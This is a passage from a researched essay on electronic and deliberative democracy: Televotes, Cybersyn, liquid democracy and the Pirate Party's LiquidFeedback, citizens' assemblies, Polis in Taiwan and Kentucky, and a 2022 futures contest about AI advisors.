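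The Hawaii Televote was deliberately slower, giving people time to read and talk to family and friends before they voted by telephone. From 1978 the political scientists Ted Becker and Christa Slaton telephoned randomly chosen residents and posted a booklet of facts and opposing arguments to those who agreed to take part. A typical round involved several hundred people. The method resembled Fishkin's later deliberative poll, except that participants did not meet in organised groups. Random selection also avoided ORAKEL's reliance on whoever chose to call. But the Televotes were university studies with no official force, so legislators could ignore the results, and the researchers had to find money and partners for each new round.

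Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, made the electronic town hall part of his 1992 presidential campaign. He promised to explain national problems on television and have viewers respond, with the results broken down by congressional district so that each representative could see what local people wanted. He lost the election, winning about 19% of the vote and no states, so he never had the chance to try the plan as president.

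His movement did hold a televised referendum in March 1993, using postal ballots. One question was whether laws should "eliminate all possibilities" of special interests giving huge sums of money to candidates. Nearly everyone who replied said yes. The polling firm Yankelovich put the same question to a random sample, and about 80% agreed. It then asked another sample whether the law should prohibit interest groups from contributing, or whether they had a right to support the candidates they liked. About 40% favoured a ban. Changing the wording had lowered support much more than random sampling had.

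Faster counting would not have corrected that result. The telex network worked well in the Chilean strike because an official who read that a road was closed understood the message and could send a question back. When the government sees only a percentage on a television screen or a needle on a dial, it doesn't learn citizens' reasons, and they get no reply. ORAKEL, MINERVA and the Televote each added some discussion or study, which made them slower and harder to run.

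### Participatory or technocratic?

Historians and veterans of Cybersyn still disagree about how democratic it was. Beer wanted workers to design the models of their own factories, since they knew the plants best, and he began planning courses to teach them the new tools. He defended the big buttons in the operations room by saying that workers' committees could use them without knowing how to type. He also said the buttons removed "the girl" between the men and the machinery. Medina takes this remark as a sign that men would keep power and that clerical staff did not count as workers.

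Medina finds that practice fell well short of the plan. The engineers had instructions to work with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never knew Cybersyn existed. One team member, who modelled textile factories, complained that managers wanted tools for running things in the traditional way and that the result was "not even a halfway revolution".

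Espejo remembers it differently. He writes that engineers agreed on the key figures with managers and workers. He thinks critics pay too much attention to the technology, and that the lasting achievement was Beer's model of organisation. He concedes that the operations room displayed a lot of information but offered few ways to communicate decisions to anyone outside.

The two accounts may describe different factories. At MADEMSA, which made household appliances, the interventor reported that the production figures motivated employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses. When he left, the factory stopped all work on Cybersyn. If the workers' role depended that much on one manager, they had little control over the system.

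Evgeny Morozov, who retold the story in his podcast *The Santiago Boys*, acknowledges the tension between technocracy and democracy, but he thinks the British leftists who called Beer a technocrat ignored the difficulties Chile faced. According to Figueroa's *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (2023), Morozov also sees Cybersyn's architecture as similar to that of Operation Condor, the campaign in which South American dictatorships tracked down and killed their opponents. Figueroa concludes that the same technology can serve completely different political goals.

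The record supports Medina on what happened in most factories, but the coup came before Beer's training courses could have any effect, so we can't know whether they would have changed that. In April 1973 Beer warned that the system's tools could become "instruments of oppression" if people took it apart and used only some of them. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar. He also said that members of Chile's opposition parties had written to congratulate him on the design, and that workers' participation was the only feature they did not want.

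## Liquid democracy in theory and in the German Pirate Party

Liquid democracy requires less of citizens than Fuller's daily vote. Each person can vote directly on a question or give their vote to a delegate, who can pass it on again. The person can take the vote back at any time. Some entrants in scenario contests since 2022 have included liquid democracy in their future worlds, but the idea is more than fifty years old, and a political party has already used it without AI.

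### From Miller to Ford

In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, suggested that election candidates could pass spare votes to one another. The economist Gordon Tullock went further in 1967, proposing that each citizen could choose any representative and that each representative would have as many votes in the legislature as he had supporters. A man with no other supporters could still vote for himself "by wire" while watching the proceedings at home.

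*A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process* (Miller, 1969) added the option of voting directly on each law. James C. Miller III had read predictions that every home would have a computer console within 20 or 30 years. He proposed that people use it to vote on some questions themselves and leave the rest to a proxy, whom they could replace at any time. A proxy's power might therefore change from day to day. Miller hoped the plan would satisfy both the New Left, which disliked "the establishment", and conservatives, who complained of a "liberal clique".

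Fuller had welcomed speed, but the economist Martin Shubik worried about it. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) reports that Shubik expected something like Miller's system within ten to twenty years. He feared politics would then move too fast for people who read and think about it to influence those who don't. He proposed holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

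Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, wrote a draft paper on "delegative democracy" in 2002, when several other people were proposing similar schemes online. One of them, who used the name "sayke", seems to have coined the term "liquid democracy" on a wiki that has since disappeared. In *Delegative Democracy Revisited* (2014), Ford contrasts his delegates with shareholders' proxies, who often carry a fixed yes or no vote. His delegates would attend the debate and weigh what people said before deciding. A voter who disliked the decision could choose another delegate before the next vote.

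### How a vote travels

Suppose that Maria delegates all her votes to her brother, except those on the environment, which go to her colleague Ben. Ben passes his environmental votes, along with Maria's, to Chen, a hydrologist. On a proposal about wetlands, Chen then votes with a weight of three: her own vote, Ben's and Maria's. If Maria votes on the proposal herself, Chen's weight drops to two, and Maria's other delegations stay as they were.

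Delegation chains can also form loops. If Chen delegates her environmental votes to Maria, each of the three is waiting for another to vote. The software has to detect the loop and forbid or resolve it. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) examines systems in which voters list back-up delegates, so that Chen's vote could go to her second choice instead.

Splitting votes by topic can also make a voter's ballot contradict itself, a subtler problem that *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (Christoff, 2017) analyses along with loops. For example, a town might vote on whether to build a tram line, whether to raise a local tax, and whether to do both. Maria has a different delegate for each question. The first wants the tram but not the tax, the second wants the tax but not the tram, and the third wants neither. Although each delegate is consistent, Maria ends up voting for the tram,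 for the tax and against having both.

### LiquidFeedback in the Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party, founded in 2006 to campaign on copyright and internet freedom, began using a liquid democracy platform called LiquidFeedback in May 2010. Members posted proposals, and those with enough initial support went to a vote. Members could delegate their votes on a single issue, in one of 22 subject areas or on everything. The party used the results to learn what members thought and to prepare proposals for its congresses.

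*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the platform's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The platform's 13,836 registered users had cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations. The median voter took part about 8 times, while 54 members voted more than 1,000 times each.

Delegations were also unevenly distributed. Most voters received none, and only 38 people ever held more than 100. Kling and colleagues call people with many delegations super-voters. Delegations became more concentrated over the period, and fewer members delegated to each other, so the network looked less like a group of friends and more like a few prominent delegates with followers.

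Members did not seem to choose delegates mainly for their shared opinions, and may have chosen them for their expertise or reputation instead. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. Members who assumed that a delegate would vote as they would have were often wrong.

### How the super-voters used their weight

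A delegate's weight is a poor guide to her power. Suppose three delegates have 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 to pass. The delegate with 4 votes has no more power than the delegate with 1, because each can pass a proposal only with the support of the delegate who has 5. Kling and colleagues therefore examined the actual votes to see when a delegate's weight was large enough to decide the result.

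Delegates with the power to decide a vote used it to reverse the result only about one time in three. The rest of the time, they voted with the side already winning. When the researchers removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of results stayed the same. This comparison assumes that members who delegated would otherwise not have voted. Support for proposals was often close to the two-thirds they typically needed, so a delegate with many votes could decide the result.

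Delegates also raised the approval rate. New members approved about 80% of the proposals they voted on directly, but this fell below 50% as they gained experience. When the votes that delegates cast for them were included, the rate settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds threshold. Kling and colleagues think that super-voters may have felt social pressure not to block a proposal single-handedly, and credit super-voters with preventing stagnation. A sceptical member might have objected that delegates were passing proposals that experienced voters no longer wanted.

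The researchers conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, but warn that this might not last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts the finding but argues that spreading power more evenly would still be desirable. Members also had good reason to want this, since a delegate who has behaved well for three years can still change the result of an important vote later.

### Why the Pirates stopped using it

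Activity on the platform followed the party's fortunes. It rose after the Pirates won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin in 2011. It then dropped sharply 180 days after that year's party congress, for which members had used LiquidFeedback to prepare proposals. Kling and colleagues counted members as inactive after 180 days without a login, so many had evidently stopped logging in around the time of the congress, possibly because they had finished their work on the proposals.

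The congress also started an argument about whether a system with super-voters was democratic at all, during which many users became inactive. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2020) warns that delegation could create "accidental dictators" and mentions a professor who happened to accumulate a lot of voting power in the party. The super-voters changed relatively few results, but their existence was enough to make members doubt the system. It is hard to tell how much of the decline in use this explains, because the party was also losing support. Its membership has fallen from 24,438 in January 2015 to about 4,000 today.

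The idea has meanwhile found new users in cryptocurrency, where some online organisations that control billions of dollars let their members delegate votes.

To address the problem of accidental dictators, Ford proposes letting people split their votes among delegates and rewarding them for doing so. In one version, a voter who chooses two delegates gives each of them 71% of a vote, or 141% in total, and a voter who chooses four gives each of them half a vote, or 200%. A lone celebrity would then need twice as many supporters as a team of four delegates to match their combined weight. But four delegates who always vote alike would get the same bonus, so an organised faction could double its power by putting forward four loyal members instead of one.

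### Google's trial and the secret ballot

Google employees tried liquid democracy for three years on the company's internal social network. Hardt and Lopes (2015) describe the system in *Google Votes* and argue that social-networking technology makes liquid democracy practical. The questions were small. An employee could delegate her vote on cafeteria food to a colleague and still cast her own vote on IT hardware, according to The Register's *Google bods reform DEMOCRACY in coconut or vitamin water quandry* (2015).

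Hardt and Lopes propose a "Golden Rule of Liquid Democracy", under which people who give away a vote must be able to see what the delegate does with it. A system can satisfy the rule by publishing only the ballots that carry delegated votes and letting everyone else vote in private. The Liquid Democracy Journal objected that this achieves neither of its aims, a verifiable count and a secret ballot, because voters cannot verify the count if most ballots are hidden, and Google could still see every ballot.

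The conflict between secrecy and accountability is harder to avoid in a real election. A secret ballot protects people from bribery and threats because they cannot prove how they voted, but delegates have to vote in public so that their supporters can hold them to account. Ford notes that if anyone can become a delegate, a person who wants to buy a vote can require the seller to become one and then check how she votes. Someone could also demand the delegation itself. *Delegative Democracy Revisited* reprints an online comment that imagines an employer asking new staff to sign their votes over to the chief executive along with the tax and health insurance forms. Nobody has much reason to buy or coerce votes about cafeteria food, so Google's experience is weak evidence about how liquid democracy would work in a national election.

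### When delegation makes a group less accurate

Much of the theory is about how often a group will find the right answer to a question, assuming there is one. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group of mediocre judges can do very well. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives the majority about a 98% chance of being right.

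Now suppose they all delegate to one person who is right 70% of the time. Each has chosen a better judge than herself, but the group is now right only 70% of the time, because it no longer uses the information everybody else had.

Delegation can do harm even when far fewer voters delegate. Suppose the better judge is one of the 101 and only 20 of the others delegate to her, giving her a weight of 21. When she is right, the group is almost certain to be right. When she is wrong, 51 of the remaining 80 voters must be right to outvote her, which happens only about 29% of the time. The group's accuracy falls to about 79%.

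Delegation helps most when the people who delegate know very little. If someone is right only 50% of the time, her vote adds only noise, and the group usually gains if she gives it to a better judge who does not already have too many votes.

### An impossibility result and a reply

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked in 2018 whether sensible voters could capture the benefits of delegation without the harm. They looked at local rules, under which each voter decides whether to delegate by considering only the people she knows. They defined the gain from delegation as the group's chance of being right with delegation minus its chance when everybody votes. A good rule should meet two conditions, which *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) restates:

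- **Do no harm.** For any small loss ε, the gain is greater than −ε in every sufficiently large electorate, whoever knows whom.
- **Positive gain.** There is some fixed amount γ > 0 such that, at every sufficiently large size, delegation produces a gain of at least γ in at least one possible electorate.

They proved that no local rule can meet both, even if people only delegate to someone more competent than themselves. The example with 101 voters shows why. To gain anything, a rule must sometimes have people delegate to a more competent acquaintance. But in some electorates everybody knows the same slightly better judge and nobody else, so she accumulates their votes. As the electorate grows, direct voting approaches 100% accuracy while delegation stays near 70%. The voters can't foresee this because none of them knows what the others are doing. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*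 (2022) notes that a central limit on how many votes one person may hold can avoid the problem, because whoever enforces the limit can see the whole network.

By the proof's standard, a rule fails if it performs badly on even one network. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), Halpern and colleagues instead asked what happens with high probability when chance determines people's competence and delegations. They found that delegation does no harm in large electorates under two conditions. The largest number of votes held by one person must grow more slowly than the electorate, for example from 100 votes among 10,000 people to 1,000 among a million. Delegation must also raise the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount. The benefit is greatest when delegation lifts that average from below 50% to above it, because a large electorate then goes from almost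 always wrong to almost always right.

The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is about which electorates to expect. The Pirate Party's delegations became more concentrated over time, which is some evidence against the optimistic view. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that a voter who knew she was usually wrong on yes-or-no questions could just vote the other way. But people who have been misled do not usually know it, so electorates whose voters are right less than half the time may well exist.

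### People delegate too often

More encouragingly, Mooers and colleagues also proved that in any finite group with known experts and at least two other members, there is always a pattern of delegation that beats having everybody vote, even if some of the non-experts are barely better than a coin toss. In that pattern, each person is doing the best she can, given what the others do. The improvement is small, usually 1% to 3%, and people have to delegate sparingly to get it.

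In one version of their laboratory experiment, groups of five had one expert who was right 70% of the time. The other four each learned their own accuracy, which could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If everybody votes, the group is right 71.7% of the time on average. If only the non-experts with accuracy below about 54% delegate to the expert, roughly a fifth of them, the group's accuracy rises to 73.1%. If all four non-experts delegate, it falls to 70%.

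Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Groups with delegation did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then used their data to simulate more than 100,000 repetitions of the experiment. When the two methods gave different answers, universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time.

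One explanation is that people compared the wrong numbers. Someone who is right 55% of the time may hand over her vote when she sees that an expert is right 70% of the time. That would be correct if the two of them were deciding alone, but she has to consider that other people may be delegating too. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment without the numbers. Participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether they were drifting left or right, and the experts were those who had recently done best. People still delegated often, and delegation again did worse than universal voting, so the numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

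Abstention worked better than delegation. It lets uninformed people stay out of a decision without concentrating their votes on an expert, and participants in the first experiment abstained about as often as they should have. In the simulated repetitions, abstention usually beat universal voting when the two led to different decisions. In the moving-dots task, it did slightly worse than universal voting but still better than delegation. A voter who knows nothing about a question may help more by leaving it blank than by looking for a delegate.

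Unlike the questions in these experiments, many political questions have no right answer. Green-Armytage instead defends delegation as a way to express a voter's own values more accurately than she could with limited information. If voters know how well they understand the issues and their delegates, the option to delegate can only help them do this. But that is a demanding assumption, and the Pirates agreed with their chosen delegates only ten percentage points more often than with strangers.

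### What an AI advisor could repair

An AI advisor might make it much easier to choose a delegate. LiquidFeedback made everyone's votes public, but a member who wanted to compare several possible delegates would have had to read through hundreds of their votes. An advisor could do this in seconds and point out who agreed with her on the issues she cares about. The right to take back a vote is of little use to a member who doesn't notice how her delegate is using it, so the advisor could also follow each topic and tell her when a delegate voted against her stated views, stopped voting or passed her vote to someone she had never heard of.

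The advisor could also supply information that voters in the impossibility result lack. If the platform publishes how many votes each delegate holds, the advisor could warn a user that her favourite expert already holds 5,000 and that she would do more good by voting herself. She would have to accept advice that seems wrong, since the expert does know more than she does. Participants in the laboratory delegated instead of voting themselves, and it is unknown whether a warning would have changed their minds.

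If many people use the same advisor, it may recommend the same few delegates to all of them and create new super-voters. Even people who vote directly would no longer make independent mistakes. Suppose 101 voters share an advisor. Each voter is right 65% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, where the advisor gets something wrong. Their average accuracy is still 60%, as in Condorcet's example, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time instead of 98%.

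Better advice does not protect a voter whose employer demands her vote, settle disagreements about values, or make a government act on the result. Ford lists algorithms among the delegates a voter might choose, and a program that enough people chose would itself be a super-voter. It could cast thousands of votes without the social pressure that may have restrained the Pirates' delegates.

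## Citizens' assemblies and online opinion mapping

A Pirate Party member could hand her vote to a delegate and never hear the arguments. Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls instead choose at most a few hundred people by lot and give them days or months to argue. On Polis, an online tool, thousands of people vote on each other's short statements. None of these methods requires a language model, so their results are a baseline for judging the AI mediators that researchers have tested since 2023.

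### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. A control group of 844 voters answered the same poll questions at about the same times but did not attend or see the briefing materials.

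The participants discussed 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. Nobody asked them to reach agreement. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions, so they had little reason to go along with the group.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of the 26, while the control group barely changed.

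People did not always move towards the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%. The gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further towards the Democrats than the Democrats moved away. Democrats also gave up some of their own party's ideas, such as a government savings bond for every newborn, for which their support fell from 62% to 21%. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in renewable energy and infrastructure, the parties ended up slightly further apart.

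The parties came significantly closer on only 5 of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarised. Deliberation narrowed the sharpest party divisions but did not produce general agreement. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments on the most divisive questions. People also came to like their opponents more. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' of Democrats from 20 to 35. Ratings rose most among those who had started with the most extreme opinions.

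Information alone does not seem to have this effect. In earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion, people who received information but did not discuss it changed their minds little or not at all. An AI advisor that only supplies balanced facts may therefore have little effect, though one that argues with its user might do better. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments, but this correlation does not prove that the arguments caused the change.

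It is less clear how long the changes lasted. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that more than a year later participants and the control group still differed dramatically in how they intended to vote. In PolicyEd's lesson on the experiment, students explain why people "ultimately went back to their old views". The poll had no official role, so Congress did not have to respond to it.

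### From recommendation to law in Ireland and France

Irish governments have used deliberation to prepare for referendums. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair considered same-sex marriage, and 79% of its members voted to allow it. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved it in a referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. In the final ballots, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of voters chose to remove the near-total ban from the constitution, and by the end of 2018 parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

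Unlike the Dallas questionnaires, the assembly's ballots recorded only members' final opinions, not how many had changed their minds. The results also depended on the government, which never held the referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 that the convention had recommended. In 2024 voters rejected by large margins two amendments, on the family and on care, that grew out of another assembly's work. The government had changed that assembly's wording, so it is hard to know whether voters were rejecting the citizens' ideas or the politicians' version.

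France gave its citizens' assembly a much broader task. After the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked a convention of 150 people chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. The convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

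Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. He rejected three of them almost immediately, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. Early in 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Estimates of how many proposals became law differ widely, depending on whether weakened ones are included.

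### How Polis finds agreement

Polis costs far less per person than flying voters to Dallas. Participedia traces its design to the Iranian protests of 2009 and 2010 and the Occupy Wall Street movement of 2011, which showed how hard it is for a very large group to communicate. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it as a way to extend deliberation beyond small groups meeting in person. It works in five steps:

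1. The organiser asks an open question, and participants answer with short statements.
2. Other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement they see. They cannot reply to it, but they can write a statement of their own.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It can record agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
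4. It then groups people who voted alike. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) names the two standard techniques involved. Principal components analysis finds the patterns of voting that separate people most and uses the strongest two to place everyone on a flat map. K-means clustering divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest of several centres, moving each centre to the middle of its group, and repeating until the groups settle.
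5. Finally, it scores each statement for agreement across the groups.

The score is called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, then divides the first by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups:

Score = ∏ (*A*<sub>g</sub> + 1) / (*V*<sub>g</sub> + 2)

Here *A*<sub>g</sub> is the number of agreements in group *g*, and *V*<sub>g</sub> is the number of votes. The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and she agreed, the group contributes 2/3 instead of 1.

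Suppose 100 people have voted on two statements and Polis has divided them into a group of 60 and a group of 40.

| | Agreements in group of 60 | Agreements in group of 40 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 58 | 8 | 66% | 59/62 × 9/42 ≈ 0.20 |
| Statement B | 40 | 26 | 66% | 41/62 × 27/42 ≈ 0.43 |

An ordinary poll would show a tie between statements A and B. Polis ranks statement B much higher because about two thirds of each group supports it, while four fifths of the smaller group declined to support statement A. Statement B is therefore the better candidate for a bridging statement. Critics worry, however, that promoting such statements can hide serious conflicts.

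The score gives each group equal weight, so a group of 40 can lower a statement's score as much as a group of 60 can. This protects minorities but departs from the principle that every person's vote counts the same. Scores from different conversations are also hard to compare because they depend on the number of groups. Ignoring the small correction, a statement with two thirds support in every group scores about 0.44 with two groups and about 0.30 with three.

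Polis mostly aggregates opinions, since nobody has to give a reason or answer an objection.

### vTaiwan and Uber

The best-known test of Polis took place in Taiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China, and by the end of the year the premier had resigned. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the government then worked with g0v, a network of activist programmers known for building clearer versions of official websites. The network launched vTaiwan, a process for drafting rules with the public.

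In 2015 vTaiwan took up UberX, a service in which people without taxi licences carried passengers in their own cars. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the page that opened the online discussion, asked whether UberX should follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. The organisers told people to start each statement with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements and not to write questions. They said the system was meant to find the different groups of opinion and the views those groups shared, not to count how many people were on each side.

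Uber did its own analysis of the results and counted more than 30,000 interactions. On one statement about safety, 81% of people who had used Uber agreed, compared with 34% of those who had not. The company attributed the gap to non-users' misunderstandings and doubts, and concluded that it should publicise its safety features better. Uber was making the agreement assumption, because it treated a disagreement as a lack of information. Some non-users may have understood the safety features and still wanted stricter rules.

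People on both sides did agree on some things. One statement with about 95% support urged the government to use the dispute to make taxi companies raise their standards. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed the results at a livestreamed meeting. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app. In a conversation published on archive.tw, Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, describes these "e-taxis" as a result of the 2015 consultation. They could charge more when it rained, but never less than the taxi meter.

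The settlement did not end the dispute. Uber began working with rental car companies, and in February 2019 the transport ministry proposed a rule against that model too. This time the ministry ran its own 60-day consultation. When it closed, an official told the Taipei Times (2019) that "our directive remains unchanged" and that Uber had to choose between becoming a rental company and becoming a taxi company. Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the process had excluded drivers, rental companies, customers and the platforms. Uber had an interest in saying so, and the ministry said it would review public comments.

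Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed Taiwanese drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that regulation made their work legitimate, but it also restricted who could use the platforms and changed the nature of the job.

By then vTaiwan had lost much of its influence. Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had asked g0v to build it, left office in 2016, and after about 2018 officials brought it few major questions. They had never been required to use it or follow its results. Small and colleagues write that Polis has directly affected legislation. The new taxi category partly supports this claim, but officials and companies still had to negotiate after the voting, and the process worked only while people in government wanted it to.

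### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects to have 233,000 by 2050. About 2,000 people there used Polis in 2018, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. In 2025 the county government tried it on a larger scale with Jigsaw, a Google technology unit. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains that from 14 February to 17 March, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could say what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years.

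The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 responses, or about 131 responses each. The average person therefore responded to only about 3% of the 3,940 ideas that participants submitted. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the turnout as equivalent to one in ten residents of the city, but it was closer to one in twenty for the whole county.

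AI was used mostly after the voting closed. Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini language model, sorted the ideas into topics, measured the agreement on each and drafted a report. Google Cloud estimates that this saved 28 days of work. It also says that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, though this figure doesn't measure the plan's quality.

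The most popular ideas included finding new uses for empty shops, opening more restaurants on the north side of the city, and bringing in more medical specialists so that patients would not have to travel an hour to Nashville, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. In *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told Bowling Green Daily News that more than 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive.

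About 100 local volunteers in eight groups then combined the results with their own ideas. InnoEngine, the consultancy managing the project for the county, merged their reports with guidance from a committee of local officials and the Chamber of Commerce. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026, more than a year after the voting ended.

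At least two popular ideas, developing the riverfront and attracting more medical specialists, are among the plan's nine priorities. Much of the wording is cautious. For example, the volunteers recommend investigating whether a land trust is viable and exploring where the city could build more densely. Their first priority is a coordinated story about the region, told with "oneness". The plan lists no vote totals beside its recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much of this the public asked for. Most of the volunteers are listed with an employer or organisation, and only three simply as local residents.

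The BG2050 Initiative also recommends five-year plans, with milestones after one and three years, and more rounds of public feedback. Its leaders write that they want the report to be acted on. The county and other institutions still have to decide which recommendations to fund.

### Volunteers and non-binding results

Two common objections to Polis exercises are that the participants are volunteers and that officials can ignore the results. The organisers in Kentucky have a reasonable answer to the first. The National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* entry for Bowling Green argues that ordinary public hearings drew the same small group each time and in practice shut out shift workers, young adults and rural residents. Gizmodo reports that the online exercise reached people who were disengaged from politics or could not leave work for a meeting, and that automatic translation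 helped immigrants take part.

This is a good argument for using Polis instead of a public hearing, but it does not make the participants representative. Even if all 7,890 had voted on the riverfront and 80% had supported it, those supporters would be about 4% of the county's residents. The other residents might well agree, but the exercise cannot show that they do.

vTaiwan's reply, that it was not counting heads, is stronger. If the aim is to find statements that different groups can support, it matters less whether each group is the right size. But every important group still has to turn up. A statement can get a high score because the people who would have objected never saw it.

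Random selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Participedia describes the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit whose organisers tried to make the participants match the country's population. Only a small minority of people were willing to commit to attending, and of the thousand who did, 704 came. Organisers can also combine random selection with the online method. According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, a national project inspired by Bowling Green recruited about 2,500 people at random, five from each congressional district. A random sample of that size can estimate national opinion to within about two percentage points, but five people are too few to show a member of Congress what her district thinks. Ross Perot had wanted his electronic town hall to provide that district-level information.

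The Computational Democracy Project answers the second objection by saying that residents of Bowling Green used the record of their 2018 conversation to hold officials to account. A published record does make it more embarrassing to ignore a popular idea, but vTaiwan's decline suggests that embarrassment does little to constrain officials once those who supported the process have left.

Making the results binding would give participants real power, but it would also make the first objection much more serious, because one resident in twenty would be deciding for everyone else. Philipp Verpoort, who helps run a foundation that selects members for citizens' assemblies, told Scientific American that people trust a decision when they see "people like them" making it. In Ireland, a group chosen by lot only made a recommendation, and the whole electorate then voted on the resulting amendment. This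 works well for a single question such as same-sex marriage. France's 149 climate proposals would have been much harder to put on a ballot, and the government and parliament chose among them instead.

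## AI advisors and AI-run politics in the imagined worlds of 2022 and after

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for visions of the year 2045 in which most things turn out well. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries, and 20 teams became finalists.

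### The rules of the contest

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The contest's rules required that AGI had existed for at least five years by 2045 and that the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance of power. The world had to have avoided major war and other global catastrophes, and it could not be dystopian. Each team wrote a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers of under 250 words to a set of questions. Each team also made a picture, a video, music or something similar.

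The institute wanted to counter the gloomy futures common in the media. It asked entrants for plausible and consistent worlds but told them that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and that they did not have to choose the most likely course of events.

Rules like these favour institutions that work. A team could describe an advisor that deceives its user, or a demagogue who captures a new voting system, but only if people had largely put things right by 2045. Suppose a voting system would work in 10 possible futures out of 100, and that 80% of the futures where it works are peaceful and prosperous, compared with 10% of those where it fails. That gives 8 good futures in which the system works and 9 in which it fails. Someone who looks only at the good futures will see it work in 47% of them, although its real chance of working is 10%. The contest probably pushed the figure higher, because a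 team that invents a voting system usually wants it to be the reason things went well.

Eight teams later discussed their worlds on *Imagine A World* (2023), a Future of Life Institute podcast series. In the episode on AI advisors, the host, Guillaume Riesen, said that AI assistants were among the more common features of the submissions, but he gave no figure.

Some people disliked the contest's rules from the start. Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that commenters on an online forum had called the rules unrealistic or thought a world with AGI would be too alien to describe. He argued with them so much that he decided he might as well enter, and his team won a second prize.

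### "Computing Counsel"

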